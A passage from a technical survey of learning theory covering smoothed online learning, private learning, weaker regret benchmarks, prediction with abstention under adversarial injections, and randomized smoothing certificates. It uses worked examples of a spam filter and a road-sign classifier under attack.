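A designer who has already chosen H may need a much weaker condition than generalized smoothness. Suppose inputs are points in the plane. In each round, the adversary picks a circle around the origin with a radius between 0.5 and 1, and the input is a uniformly random point on that circle. The circles are disjoint and the adversary can give any one of them probability 1, so N is infinite. Classifiers that output 1 within some distance of the origin are unlearnable, because the adversary can run a binary search on the radius.

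Linear classifiers are still learnable on the same data. Blanchard and Kpotufe proved that they only need the condition p(A) ≤ ρ(μ(A)) to hold when A is a slab, the region between two parallel lines (hyperplanes in higher dimensions). Checking this amounts to projecting the data onto every direction and checking that cut-offs are learnable on each projection. A slab of width 0.01 contains at most 6.4% of any of the circles, and this share goes to zero as the slab gets thinner.

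Noisy images do much better on the projection test. Under Gaussian noise of scale s, a slab of width w has probability at most w/(s√(2π)), which is 1.6w for s = 0.25, whether the data have one dimension or 3,072. Block, Simchowitz and Tedrake (2023), in *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems*, rely on this property, which they call directional smoothness. They study systems such as a robot arm touching an object, whose motion follows different linear rules in different regions and can jump at the boundaries. Without smoothness, an adversary can keep moving the system back and forth across a boundary and force a regret of at least T/2. With directional smoothness, the regret of their ERM-based method grows more slowly than T and only polynomially with the dimension, although they acknowledge that its dependence on T may be far from optimal.

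The result of Blanchard and Kpotufe extends to classifiers that are linear in fixed features, such as polynomials or the last layer of a neural network. The test then applies to the features, and noise in the original inputs may not spread the features out in every direction. For instance, a feature that rounds its input to a whole number has a distribution with point masses, and μ must have matching ones. The class is unlearnable if the adversary can hit infinitely many separate values in even one direction.

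For linear classifiers, the same families P are learnable against oblivious and adaptive adversaries, but this is not true for all classes. Suppose each input is a finite list of real numbers, and each classifier outputs 1 only on the beginnings of one particular list. This class has d = 1. In every round, the adversary names a list, and a random number between 0 and 1 is added to its end. An oblivious adversary must name its lists in advance, so any fixed classifier outputs 1 on the new input with probability zero, and a learner that always predicts 0 has no regret. An adaptive adversary can choose each label by flipping a coin. After a 1, it names the input that just occurred, and after a 0, it names the same list as before. Any learner then errs in half of the rounds on average, while one classifier makes no mistakes.

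Blanchard and Kpotufe's condition for arbitrary classes and adaptive adversaries uses a version of the Littlestone tree in which the adversary only needs to produce useful inputs with probability at least ε. An input is useful for one round if the data so far allow either label. It is useful for k rounds if, after either label, some distribution in P has probability at least ε of producing an input that is useful for k − 1 rounds. H is learnable under P exactly when, for every ε, there is a largest k, written k(ε), for which some distribution in P has probability at least ε of producing an input that is useful for k rounds. In the realizable setting, a learner that predicts the label that would leave the adversary more rounds, as SOA does, makes at most on the order of εT + k(ε) mistakes. k(ε) is L when P contains all distributions and at most of order d log(2d/ε) when P contains only one.

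For linear classifiers, the learner doesn't need to know P. In the realizable setting, Blanchard and Kpotufe's method finds the region where every linear classifier that fits the data predicts 0 and the region where every one predicts 1, then gives a new input the label of the nearer region. This method has sublinear regret for every P under which linear classifiers are learnable, but the result doesn't give a single rate that holds for all of them.

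### Constraining the whole sequence instead of each round

All these conditions limit what the adversary can do in a single round, given the past, so they can exclude very simple data. Suppose one score is drawn uniformly at random and then repeated in every round. After the first round, the distribution of each score given the past is a point mass at a location nobody could have listed in advance. Yet a learner could easily simulate such sequences.

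*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on each round with a simulator of the entire input sequence. Inputs may depend on each other in any way, as long as the learner can draw sequences from a process close to the real one. The labels come from a function fixed before the inputs are drawn. If this function belongs to H and the simulator is exact, T simulated sequences are enough for a regret of order d log T.

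If the labelling function is outside H, complete simulated sequences are not enough, even when H is the class of cut-offs. Suppose the real process picks one of N hidden paths through the tree of scores, each in its own part of the range and with its own correct cut-off. A learner that draws N simulated sequences misses the real path with probability at least 1/4, in which case it errs in half of the rounds on average.

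A conditional simulator, which can continue any given beginning of a sequence, solves this problem. With it, an efficient ERM-based method has a regret of order

√(dT(1 + K)),

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the simulator's error. It is the average logarithm of how many times more probable a real sequence is under the true process than under the simulator.

One application is a system whose state is n numbers and changes by an unknown linear rule plus Gaussian noise. Applying efficient methods for smoothed data directly would introduce a factor exponential in n, for the same reason as with the noisy images. Voitovych and colleagues built a simulator that draws a linear rule at random and updates it as data arrive. Its K is at most of order n³, up to logarithmic factors, even if the effect of the system's starting point never fades.

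The approach allows strong dependence between inputs but restricts the labels. With a conditional simulator, labels may depend on past inputs and on the learner's predictions, but they must not carry information about future inputs beyond what the past inputs give. If labels can depend on future inputs, the worst-case game's random path through the tree, in which each label gives the direction of the next step, still forces a regret of at least T/2 on any class with infinite L, even if the learner knows the distribution of the inputs exactly. The standard bounds for smooth adversaries with known μ do not restrict the labels in this way.

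### The same condition in private learning

Generalized smoothness also determines which distributions allow private learning, where the examples are independent and there is no adversary. A randomized learner is differentially private if replacing one training example barely changes the distribution of its output. Formally, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set E of outputs,

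Pr[output on S is in E] ≤ e^α · Pr[output on S′ is in E] + β,

where small α and β mean strong privacy. Haghtalab and colleagues recall that if the data can come from any distribution, a class is privately learnable exactly when its Littlestone dimension L is finite. Real-valued cut-offs are therefore not privately learnable in general, although d = 1.

Suppose the inputs come from an unknown distribution in a known family P. Blanchard and colleagues proved that if P is generalized smooth, every class with finite d is privately learnable. Conversely, P must be generalized smooth if all classes that behave like cut-offs are privately learnable under P with α = 0.1 and a β that shrinks slightly faster than the inverse square of the sample size.

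The private learner uses the same finite cover as the online one. The cover depends on μ and not on the training data, so building it reveals nothing about any example. The learner then picks a classifier from the cover at random, strongly favouring those with few training errors. For a σ-smooth family, privacy adds order d log(1/(σε))/(αε) to the number of examples needed to reach excess error ε. For the mail filter with σ = 1/1,024, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, this is about 2,000 more examples, ignoring constants.

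A finite data set consists of point masses, so it cannot be smooth relative to a uniform μ on a continuous range. To answer statistical questions about a data set privately, Haghtalab and colleagues require only that some σ-smooth distribution gives nearly the same answers as the data. For example, if 10,000 scores are evenly spaced, the share above any cut-off is within 0.0001 of the share under the uniform distribution. If the answers match exactly, the error of their private method depends on d and log(1/σ) rather than on the number of possible inputs or questions.

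## Keeping the worst-case sequence and asking less of the learner

An adversary that can set real-valued scores exactly is not smooth under any base measure, and when the classifiers are cut-offs, it can make every learner err in half of the rounds. A learner can still have a useful guarantee against such an adversary if the standard is lower. One option is to compare the learner with something weaker than the best classifier in H, and another is to let it abstain from some predictions.

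### Three weaker benchmarks

In *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, Montasser and colleagues let the adversary choose every input and label, and change only the benchmark. They define three benchmarks. Under each, a classifier is wrong if it mislabels an input or labels it correctly by too small a margin.

In the ball benchmark, a classifier h counts as wrong in round t if it gives the wrong label to any point within a distance γ of xₜ. The benchmark is the smallest number of rounds that any classifier in H gets wrong by this rule. For the mail filter with γ = 0.01, a cut-off of 0.5 counts as right on a spam message only if the message scores at least 0.51, and on a legitimate message only if it scores below 0.49.

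The noise benchmark adds Gaussian noise of scale s to each input xₜ. A classifier h counts as wrong on xₜ if it mislabels at least a fraction ½ − ε/2 of the noisy copies. With ε = 0.1, h must correctly label more than 55% of them.

The output-margin benchmark applies to functions f that take values between −1 and 1, where the sign of f(x) is the predicted label. On an example x with label y = ±1, f counts as wrong if y·f(x) ≤ γ, so even a correct prediction is an error when |f(x)| ≤ γ.

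The ball benchmark resembles robust error, but nobody perturbs the inputs in this game, and the balls serve only to weaken the competitor. The learner has to label only the inputs that occur, and the guarantee still holds if it mislabels points right next to them.

### A cover of the input space

Let K be the number of balls of radius γ that it takes to cover all possible inputs. Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner can keep its expected mistakes within

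√(dT ln(eK/d))

of the ball benchmark on every sequence. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Choose K points such that every input x lies within γ of at least one of them, and let φ(x) be one such point.
2. List all the labellings of the K points that H can produce, and treat each one as an expert.
3. In each round, run exponential weights on the experts, where each expert predicts the label that it gives to φ(xₜ).

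The proof compares a classifier h in H with the expert g that gives the same labels to the K points. Suppose h gives the correct label yₜ to every point within γ of xₜ. The point φ(xₜ) is one of these, so g also predicts yₜ. So whenever g makes a mistake, h mislabels some point within γ of xₜ, and the ball benchmark counts that round as a mistake for h. The best expert therefore makes no more mistakes than the ball benchmark.

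With N experts, exponential weights makes at most √(½ T ln N) more mistakes on average than the best expert, and Sauer's bound limits N to (eK/d)ᵈ when K is at least d. Together these give a stronger bound than the one stated, with an extra factor of ½ under the square root.

For the mail filter with γ = 0.01, the 50 points 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99 cover all scores between 0 and 1. Cut-offs can label these points in 51 ways, so there are at most 51 experts. Over 10,000 rounds the regret is at most √(½ · 10,000 · ln 51), or about 140. The general formula gives a bound of about 222 because it uses Sauer's bound instead of an exact count. Reducing γ to 0.000001 requires 500,000 points but raises the bound from 140 to only about 256.

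### What the weaker benchmark leaves out

These numbers are consistent with the infinite Littlestone dimension of cut-offs. If the spammer follows a random path through the tree of scores, then after about seven rounds all later scores lie within 0.01 of the cut-off that fits every label. The ball benchmark therefore counts this perfect cut-off as wrong in almost every round. A cut-off far from these scores is wrong in about half of the rounds. The benchmark is therefore about 5,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, roughly the same as random guessing.

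The guarantee is informative when few messages score close to a good cut-off. If the best cut-off mislabels 300 messages and another 200 lie within 0.01 of it on the correct side, the filter makes at most about 640 mistakes on average. A smaller γ excludes fewer messages but slightly increases the regret. The learner does not have to choose γ in advance, because it can run exponential weights over several values at once. Montasser and colleagues note that this adds only a term that grows like log log(1/γ).

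The bound also improves when the benchmark is low. With 51 experts, if some cut-off counts as wrong in only 100 rounds, the formula for weighted voting with few mistakes gives a bound of about 132, regardless of the number of rounds.

No learner can do much better on the mail filter. The spammer can use only 50 scores, spaced slightly more than 0.02 apart. A cut-off in the middle of a gap is more than 0.01 from every score, so its mistake count is the same under the ball benchmark as under the ordinary one. A binary search on these scores has five levels, and the lower bound √(LT/8) with L = 5 gives a regret of about 79. The best achievable regret over 10,000 rounds is therefore between about 79 and 140.

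Montasser and colleagues extend this to every input space and every d up to the size of its cover. They reuse the construction for smooth adversaries, with disjoint balls in place of cells. The resulting class forces regret of order √(dT log(K′/d)), where K′ is the size of a cover with radius 2γ.

The size of the input space therefore matters here, unlike in the bound d/ε for perturbed test inputs. In n dimensions, ln K for the unit ball is at most n ln(1 + 2/γ), which puts a factor of n under the square root. A small dual VC dimension d* does not help, since d* is at most 1 for the classes in the lower bound.

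### Noise and output margins

The algorithm for the noise benchmark also starts with a cover, but with a radius of about 0.31sε. Moving an input by a small distance changes the share of noisy copies that h mislabels by at most 0.8/s times that distance, so each input can borrow the noisy copies of a nearby cover point. Uniform convergence shows that order d/ε² fixed copies per cover point are representative for all of H. The experts are the labellings of all these copies, and each expert predicts the majority label among the copies at φ(xₜ). If K is now the size of this finer cover, the regret is of order

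√(dT ln(K/ε²)).

On the unit ball in n dimensions, this is of order √(dnT ln(1/(sε))). A lower bound for inputs between 0 and 1 shows that the factor ln(1/(sε)) is necessary for some classes, so a learner cannot in general compete with this benchmark when s = 0 or ε = 0.

Alternatively, the learner can add Gaussian noise to the inputs itself and run an algorithm for smoothed data on the result. Its benchmark is then the best classifier's average number of mistakes on the noisy inputs, which can be much weaker than the noise benchmark. For example, if a classifier is right on exactly 60% of the noisy copies of every message, it makes about 4,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds under the average benchmark and none under the noise benchmark with ε = 0.1.

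The output-margin benchmark also requires the functions to change slowly, so that moving an input by a distance r changes f by at most Λr. With a cover of radius γ/(2Λ), a function with a margin above γ at x still has the right sign at φ(x), so the earlier proof applies. The regret is again of order √(dT ln(eK/d)), where d is the pseudo-dimension and K is the size of this cover. A second version of the bound replaces d with the fat-shattering dimension, which can be much lower because it ignores variations in f that are small compared with γ.

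An output margin guarantees nothing without a limit on Λ. A classifier that outputs −1 on one side of a cut-off and 1 on the other has a margin of 1 at every score, however close to the cut-off, so the spammer can still run the full binary search.

### Halfspaces and the Perceptron

For halfspaces through the origin, all three benchmarks measure an input's distance from the decision boundary. The ball and output-margin benchmarks are identical, and the noise benchmark equals them when γ is s times the (½ + ε/2)-quantile of the standard normal distribution. For example, γ is about 0.01 when s = 0.08 and ε = 0.1.

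Covering the input space is wasteful for these classifiers. Montasser and colleagues instead cover the set of weight vectors of length 1. If the inputs have length at most B, a change of γ/B in the weights changes the output by at most γ. A classifier with a sufficient margin therefore has a neighbour in the cover that makes the same prediction. In n dimensions, this gives a regret of at most

√(nT ln(1 + 2B/γ)).

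The Perceptron's regret bound is √T·B/γ. It does not depend on n, but it grows much faster than the bound from covering the weights as γ shrinks. With n = 100, B = 1, γ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, covering the weights gives a bound of about 2,300, the Perceptron's is 10,000, and covering the inputs gives about 23,000. The last two are not below T, so they give no guarantee.

The Perceptron also has a different benchmark, the hinge loss

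max(0, γ − y·f(x))/γ.

It counts a narrowly correct prediction as part of a mistake, but it can count one bad error as up to 1 + B/γ mistakes, which is 101 in this example. The margin benchmark counts each of these as one mistake.

When some halfspace has the required margin on every input, the Perceptron makes at most B²/γ² mistakes, as Albert Novikoff proved in 1962. The halving algorithm on the cover of weight vectors makes at most n log₂(1 + 2B/γ) mistakes. With the same numbers, the bounds are 10,000 and 765. Neither depends on the number of bits per feature.

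With 150,528 features and B = 1, the Perceptron's limit is still 10,000, while halving's rises to over a million. But B = 1 is often unrealistic in high dimensions, because the length of an input typically grows like √n. If each of 100 features has a size of about 1, B is about 10, and the limits for γ = 0.01 are about one million for the Perceptron and 1,100 for halving.

### Partial classes with a finite Littlestone dimension

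We can state the same results without a new benchmark by replacing H with a class of partial classifiers, which may leave some inputs unlabeled. Each h in H becomes a partial classifier that agrees with h at x if h gives the same label to the whole ball of radius γ around x, and is undefined at x otherwise. If being undefined counts as an error, the ordinary regret for this partial class is exactly the regret against the ball benchmark.

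The Littlestone dimension is defined as before, except that the classifier matching a path must be defined at every input along it. For cut-offs with γ = 0.01, the dimension falls from infinity to 5. The halving algorithm on the 51 experts makes at most five mistakes when some cut-off has the required margin throughout, and the spammer can force five using the 50 spaced scores. In general, the dimension is at most d log₂(eK/d).

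SOA also works on partial classes, so it gives an optimal learner for each specific H and γ, even where the general bound is loose. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough for private learning of ordinary classes, but Montasser and colleagues list as open whether it is enough for partial classes.

The input-space cover also yields a bound for tolerant robust learning, though Montasser has since obtained a smaller one with bagging.

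### The computational cost

The exponential weights algorithm keeps one weight per expert, which is easy for 51 cut-offs. But for halfspaces with n = 100, B = 1 and γ = 0.01, the bound on the number of weight vectors in the cover is 201¹⁰⁰, or about 10²³⁰.

Montasser and colleagues point to two faster methods for halfspaces. If some halfspace has the required margin on every input, cutting-plane methods, which work much like the ellipsoid method for smoothed data, make on the order of n log(B/γ) mistakes at most. In the agnostic setting, a 2024 method by Jian Qian, Alexander Rakhlin and Nikita Zhivotovskiy has regret of order √(nT log(1/γ)), but its benchmark is the hinge loss. It runs in polynomial time if the learner can sample efficiently from certain distributions.

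Competing with the margin benchmark itself seems harder. The best known algorithms for halfspaces take time exponential in 1/γ even when the data are independent.

### Abstaining on injected inputs

A learner that may abstain does not need a margin. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) studied a stream in which an adversary first decides, in each round, whether to inject an input of its choice. If it does not, the input is drawn independently from a fixed clean distribution. One classifier in H labels every input correctly, including the injected ones. The learner predicts or abstains and then sees the label, but never learns which inputs the adversary injected.

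The learner is penalized for every wrong prediction and for every abstention on a clean input. Abstaining on an injected input carries no penalty, so the adversary can inject any number of them without raising the learner's total penalty. For the mail filter, abstaining could mean holding a message for human review. If spammers inject 5,000 messages, a guarantee of this kind allows the filter to send all 5,000 to a reviewer.

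*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives processors as another example. A processor can guess the outcome of a condition in a program and start on the next steps early, or wait until it has evaluated the condition. A wrong guess wastes work. Waiting loses a possible speed-up if the program is ordinary, but if it is malicious, waiting only means running it at normal speed.

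Cut-offs are easy to learn in this game. The filter abstains on every score between the highest legitimate score and the lowest spam score so far, and predicts the only possible label for all other scores, so it never makes a mistake. A clean message can fall in the gap only if it is closer to the true cut-off than every earlier clean message on its side. For the i-th clean message, this has probability at most 2/i, because independent draws are equally likely to arrive in any order. Injected messages can only narrow the gap. Over 10,000 rounds, the filter abstains on at most about 20 clean messages on average, even if the spammer adapts and the filter has no information about the clean distribution.

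The same rule fails for filters that block a band of scores. Suppose the band is so narrow that no clean message ever lands in it. Every new score could still belong to the band, so the filter abstains on every clean message with a new score. To avoid this, a learner has to risk some mistakes.

### When the learner knows the clean distribution

Goel and colleagues showed that a learner that knows the clean distribution can limit these risks for every class with finite d. Their learner makes at most d² ln T mistakes and abstains on at most 6d clean inputs on average. They conjectured that the dependence on d should be linear, and Blanchard and colleagues gave a short proof of this in November 2026.

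Let V be a set of classifiers that still contains the correct one, starting with V = H. Write ρₖ(V) for the probability that V shatters k fresh draws from the clean distribution, with ρ₀ = 1. For a number β > 0, the potential of V is

Θ(V) = 1 + βρ₁(V) + β²ρ₂(V) + … + βᵈρ_d(V).

When x arrives, the learner splits V into V₀, the classifiers that label x as 0, and V₁, those that label it as 1. If both parts have a potential above ¾Θ(V), it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label whose part has the larger potential. After a mistake, it replaces V with the part that labels x correctly.

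This rule resembles SOA, with the potential in place of the Littlestone dimension. Each mistake reduces the potential to at most three quarters of its previous value. The potential starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1, so the number of mistakes is at most

d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3).

To bound the abstentions, suppose V₀ and V₁ both shatter the same k points. Then V shatters those points together with x, which makes k + 1 points. So Θ(V₀) + Θ(V₁) exceeds Θ(V) by at most the sum over k of βᵏ times the probability that V shatters x together with k fresh draws. If x is itself a clean draw, that probability averages ρₖ₊₁(V), so the sum averages at most Θ(V)/β. The learner abstains only if the sum is above Θ(V)/2, which by Markov's inequality has probability at most 2/β. Over T rounds, it abstains on at most 2T/β clean inputs on average.

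With β = T, this bound is at most two clean abstentions. For d = 10 and T = 10,000, the mistake bound is about 320, while the 2023 bounds are about 920 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions. Both learners work against adaptive adversaries, and neither needs the label after abstaining.

Hedge on a finite cover of H works against smooth adversaries, but Goel and colleagues explain why a cover under the clean distribution fails here. A classifier and its proxy in the cover agree on almost all clean inputs, but the adversary can inject inputs exactly where they disagree. After a few such inputs, the cover may contain no classifier that fits the data.

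Knowing the clean distribution is a strong requirement, because the learner has to compute the shattering probabilities exactly for whatever set V the game produces. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) note that estimating these probabilities naively from samples would take T to a power of order d.

### When the clean distribution is unknown

For a learner without this knowledge, Goel and colleagues gave bounds of order √(T log T) for classes with d = 1, and a similar bound for axis-aligned rectangles. A thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), later corrected parts of their argument for this case. Edelman and Goel then proved that an error of order √T is unavoidable for some class with d = 1.

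The proof uses a class much like the earlier one in which each classifier outputs 1 only on the beginnings of one list. A million rounds, for example, would form 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In each block, every input extends the known beginning of the hidden list by one entry, drawn uniformly from 1,000 options, only one of which is correct. The adversary picks one block at random to be clean and injects the rest. The blocks look alike, so the learner cannot tell which abstentions will count against it.

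An abstention therefore adds 1/1,000 on average to the learner's total of mistakes and clean abstentions. A prediction for a new option, made before the correct one has appeared, is wrong with probability at least 1/1,000. Each block has about 430 such rounds on average, so every learner's expected total is at least about 430. A learner that knows the clean distribution can keep this total to at most about 50.

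Edelman and Goel also found a learner for halfspaces in the plane with a combined error of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. It predicts only when a small set of past examples guarantees that a mistake would be informative. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first sublinear bound for every class with finite d, against oblivious adversaries. Their learner cannot identify which past inputs are clean, so it combines many learners, each of which relies on a different selection of those inputs. At least one selection contains only clean inputs. When mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs are balanced, both are of order T^(3/4), ignoring d and logarithmic factors.

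Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to the optimal √(dT). Their learner replaces the shattering probabilities with counts of past examples. A set of past examples is free if, for every possible labeling of the set, some classifier in H matches that labeling and fits the labels of all the other past examples. The new potential is the sum of β^|S| over all free sets S, where |S| is the number of examples in S. The learner uses the same three-quarters rule.

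The potential has to be a sum, not a proportion. If it were a proportion, the adversary could push it towards zero by injecting many copies of an old message. No copy is free, because the others fix its label, so the share of free examples would fall even though the learner had learned nothing new.

Each new example multiplies this potential by at most 1 + β, and each mistake reduces it by at least a quarter. The potential never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most about 3.5βT mistakes. To bound the abstentions, the proof shows that any history contains at most about 2d/β examples on which the learner would abstain if that example had arrived last. An oblivious adversary fixes its injections in advance, so the clean examples are equally likely to arrive in any order around them. The learner therefore abstains on the i-th clean example with probability at most about 2d/(βi).

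For d = 1, a million rounds and β = 0.001, this gives at most about 3,500 mistakes and, on average, 14,500 clean abstentions. Adding up the probabilities leaves a factor of log T in the second bound. Blanchard and colleagues remove this factor by giving older examples more weight. A smaller β means fewer mistakes and more abstentions, and their lower bound shows that no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor for all classes.

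The table omits constants and factors logarithmic in T, except where log T is the main term. The number α can take any value in [0, 1).

| Clean distribution | Injections | Classes | Mistakes | Clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Adaptive | All with finite d | d log T | At most 2 |
| Unknown | Adaptive | Cut-offs | 0 | log T |
| Unknown | Oblivious | All with finite d | T^α | dT^(1−α) |
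| Unknown | Adaptive | Linear classifiers with p features | T^α + p⁵ | p⁵T^(1−α) |

Adaptive injections are harder to handle because they depend on the order of the clean examples, so the argument about that order no longer works. Yu and Blanchard, and later Blanchard and colleagues, give bounds for adaptive adversaries only when H has a finite reduction dimension. Fitting a limited number of examples leaves a subclass of H, and this condition means that the number of different subclasses that can remain, when compared on any n test points, grows at most polynomially in n. Linear classifiers on p features satisfy the condition, but their bound contains a factor of p⁵, so with ten features p⁵√T falls below T only after ten billion rounds. It remains open whether every class with finite d is learnable against adaptive injections when the clean distribution is unknown.

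The general methods are also slow, since computing the potentials typically takes time exponential in d. They all require correct labels, even on injected inputs, whereas the bounds for weaker benchmarks allow any labels. Label errors have received little attention. The 2025 thesis covers cut-offs with random label errors, but its learner must know the clean distribution.

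## Applying the bounds to a classifier under attack

A theorem applies to a deployed classifier only if the moves in each round happen in the order the theorem assumes. The last move matters most, because noise that comes after an attacker's choice makes that choice less precise, while an attacker who acts after the noise can see the result and correct for it.

### Who moves last

Take a classifier that reads road signs from camera images. Suppose first that the camera photographs ordinary signs and an attacker then edits the image files. If the photographs are independent draws and the training data are clean, this is robust PAC learning, and the optimal bounds of Hanneke and Shaeiri apply.

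Now suppose the attacker paints the sign itself, and the camera adds noise when it takes the picture. The attacker chooses the sign before the noise is added, so this is the smoothed game, and the regret bound of Haghtalab and colleagues holds even if the attacker adapts each sign to all earlier pictures. If the attacker can take 100 pictures and submit the best one, any given outcome becomes up to 100 times more likely, so σ falls by up to a factor of 100 and the guarantee weakens.

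The same camera noise gives much less protection if the attacker edits the file after the camera has recorded it, because the classifier receives only the edited image, which may not be smooth even if the original is.

In the last case, the attacker edits the file and the classifier's owner then adds random noise before classifying it. A learner that keeps updating can run an algorithm for smoothed data on the noisy inputs. Montasser and colleagues bound its regret, measured against the best classifier's average number of mistakes on those inputs. For the mail filter with noise of scale 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 190, ignoring constants. For a model whose training is finished, the counterpart is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved its exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

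Noise that the owner adds works only if the attacker cannot predict it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) explicitly assumes an attacker who knows the model's weights and the clean input but must choose each query before the system draws new noise for it.

| Order of moves | Last to move | Result that fits | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent input, then attack | Attacker | Hanneke and Shaeiri | Robust error close to the best in H |
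| Adversarial input, then natural noise | Chance | Haghtalab and colleagues | Low regret on the noisy inputs |
| Smooth input, then attack | Attacker | No published theorem found | None that follows from smoothness alone |
| Adversarial input, then noise from the learner | Learner | Montasser and colleagues while learning, Cohen and colleagues after training | Low regret against a noisy benchmark, or a certificate for one prediction |

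### Smooth inputs that an attacker then moves

No published theorem seems to cover smooth inputs followed by an attack, so we derive the mail filter case here. Original scores are independent and uniform on [0,1], so they are as smooth as possible (σ = 1). A message is spam exactly when its original score is at least 0.5, so the attacker cannot control the labels. The attacker sees each original score and may move it by up to r = 0.05. The filter sees only the moved score, predicts the label, and then learns the true label.

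The attacker runs a binary search:

1. Start with the interval from 0.4999 to 0.5001, and take its midpoint as the target.
2. If a message's original score is between 0.4501 and 0.5499, move it to the target. Leave all other messages alone.
3. After moving a spam message, continue with the lower half of the interval. After moving a legitimate one, continue with the upper half.

Because the interval is much shorter than r, every score between 0.4501 and 0.5499 is within r of every possible target. The attacker can therefore present the target in 9.98% of rounds. Half of these messages come from above 0.5 and half from below, so the two labels are equally likely at the target, and no information available to the filter helps predict which is correct. Any filter mislabels half of these messages on average, or about 500 over 10,000 rounds, even though the cut-offs that remain in the interval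 label every presented message correctly.

Without the attack, a filter that places its cut-off in the middle of the remaining gap would make only about five mistakes. With the attack, it makes about r mistakes per round, so the total grows in proportion to T. An attacker who knows the current cut-off can cause even more mistakes by moving spam to just below it and legitimate mail to just above it. The filter then misclassifies nearly all of the roughly 1,000 usable messages.

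The smoothed bounds still hold, but they do not apply to these data. The next presented score equals the target with probability almost 0.1, and the target depends on all the earlier coin flips, so no base measure can give enough mass to every possible target.

The bounds for robust error are also consistent with the attack, because they use a different benchmark. The cut-off that labels every presented message correctly has a robust error of about 0.1, since an attacker can push any message that starts within 0.05 of the cut-off across it. No other cut-off has a lower robust error, so the robust benchmark is about 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, twice as many as the binary search forces. If the filter receives the original scores after each round, it can train on them as independent clean data. The agnostic robust bound then limits its total to about 1,000 mistakes plus a term of order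 √(dT), up to logarithmic factors.

The attacker can do the same damage to the people reading the mail without any binary search, by moving all of these messages to exactly 0.5. The filter again makes about 500 mistakes, but so does every fixed cut-off, so the regret is close to zero.

With 64-bit scores, finite precision stops the binary search after about 50 halvings, but it does not stop this simpler attack. Both attacks are more effective when the scores are less evenly spread. If the original scores are only 0.1-smooth, they can all lie between 0.45 and 0.55. The attacker can then use nearly every message, and the filter errs in about half of all rounds, as it would against an unrestricted spammer.

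Two published results come close to this order of moves, but neither gives a guarantee here. Montasser and colleagues (2021) bound the number of successful attacks on a live filter by L, but they assume that some classifier in H withstands every attack, and no cut-off does. Ashkezari studies the game in which the adversary also chooses the original inputs, and bounds the agnostic regret by order √(kT), up to logarithmic factors, where k is the depth of the deepest shattered tree of ambiguous inputs. For cut-offs, k is infinite, and the bound does not use the smoothness of the original scores.

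### Randomized smoothing as a certificate

Randomized smoothing turns any trained classifier f into a more stable one. The smoothed classifier labels an input x with the label that f gives most often to copies of x with added Gaussian noise of scale s. If f gives that label to a share p of the copies, with p above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input within a distance

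R = s Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution. With s = 0.5, a share of 90% certifies a radius of 0.64, and 99% certifies 1.16. The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible f. Suppose an attacker moves x by a distance r. Among all classifiers that give the original label to a share p of the copies around x, the share falls most for a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the move. Its share after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s), where Φ is the normal distribution function. This exceeds one half when r is less than R. When r is greater than R, the majority label changes for some classifier with the same share p, so the formula cannot be improved without more information about f.

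We have to estimate the share p by running f on many noisy copies, which limits the radius we can certify. Even if all n copies get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). The certified radius can therefore be at most about 3.8s with 100,000 copies and about 3.2s with 10,000.

On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify each image, using 100,000 copies of it. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Prediction without a certificate takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

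Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. The 2019 figures come from 500 images and a standard network, ResNet-50. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and then classify the result. They also train the classifier on noise chosen to make the denoiser's errors as harmful as possible.

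| Certified radius | Certified accuracy, 2019 | Certified accuracy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1 | 37% | 64% |
| 2 | 19% | 40% |
| 3 | 12% | 29% |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 images, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The radii are also small compared with some common attacks. A perturbation of length 3 can change each of the 150,528 values in a standard ImageNet picture by only about two levels out of 255. Changing every value by eight levels requires a length of about 12.

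Recent work by Zargarbashi and colleagues gives up part of the guarantee to save computation. In their experiments, ordinary smoothing used 2,000 passes through a ResNet per image and reached 56% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. Their faster test needs 51 passes, 50 to choose the label and one to decide whether to certify it. It certifies 56% of images, counting both correct and incorrect predictions, compared with 70% for the full method. The faster test can certify a prediction that an attack has changed, but on average it does so for at most 5% of future inputs. This is an average over all inputs, so the rate may be much higher for one category of images.

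### Why a smoothed classifier is not smoothed data

Unlike the similarly named smoothed-data model, randomized smoothing places no condition on the data. An attacker can choose the input exactly, and the owner then adds noise to copies of it and runs f on those copies. The certificate covers one prediction of one trained model, so it does not involve μ, σ or the VC dimension. It also does not show whether the predicted label is correct. Certified accuracy does measure correctness, using the labels of a test set, but it carries over to new images only if they come from the same distribution.

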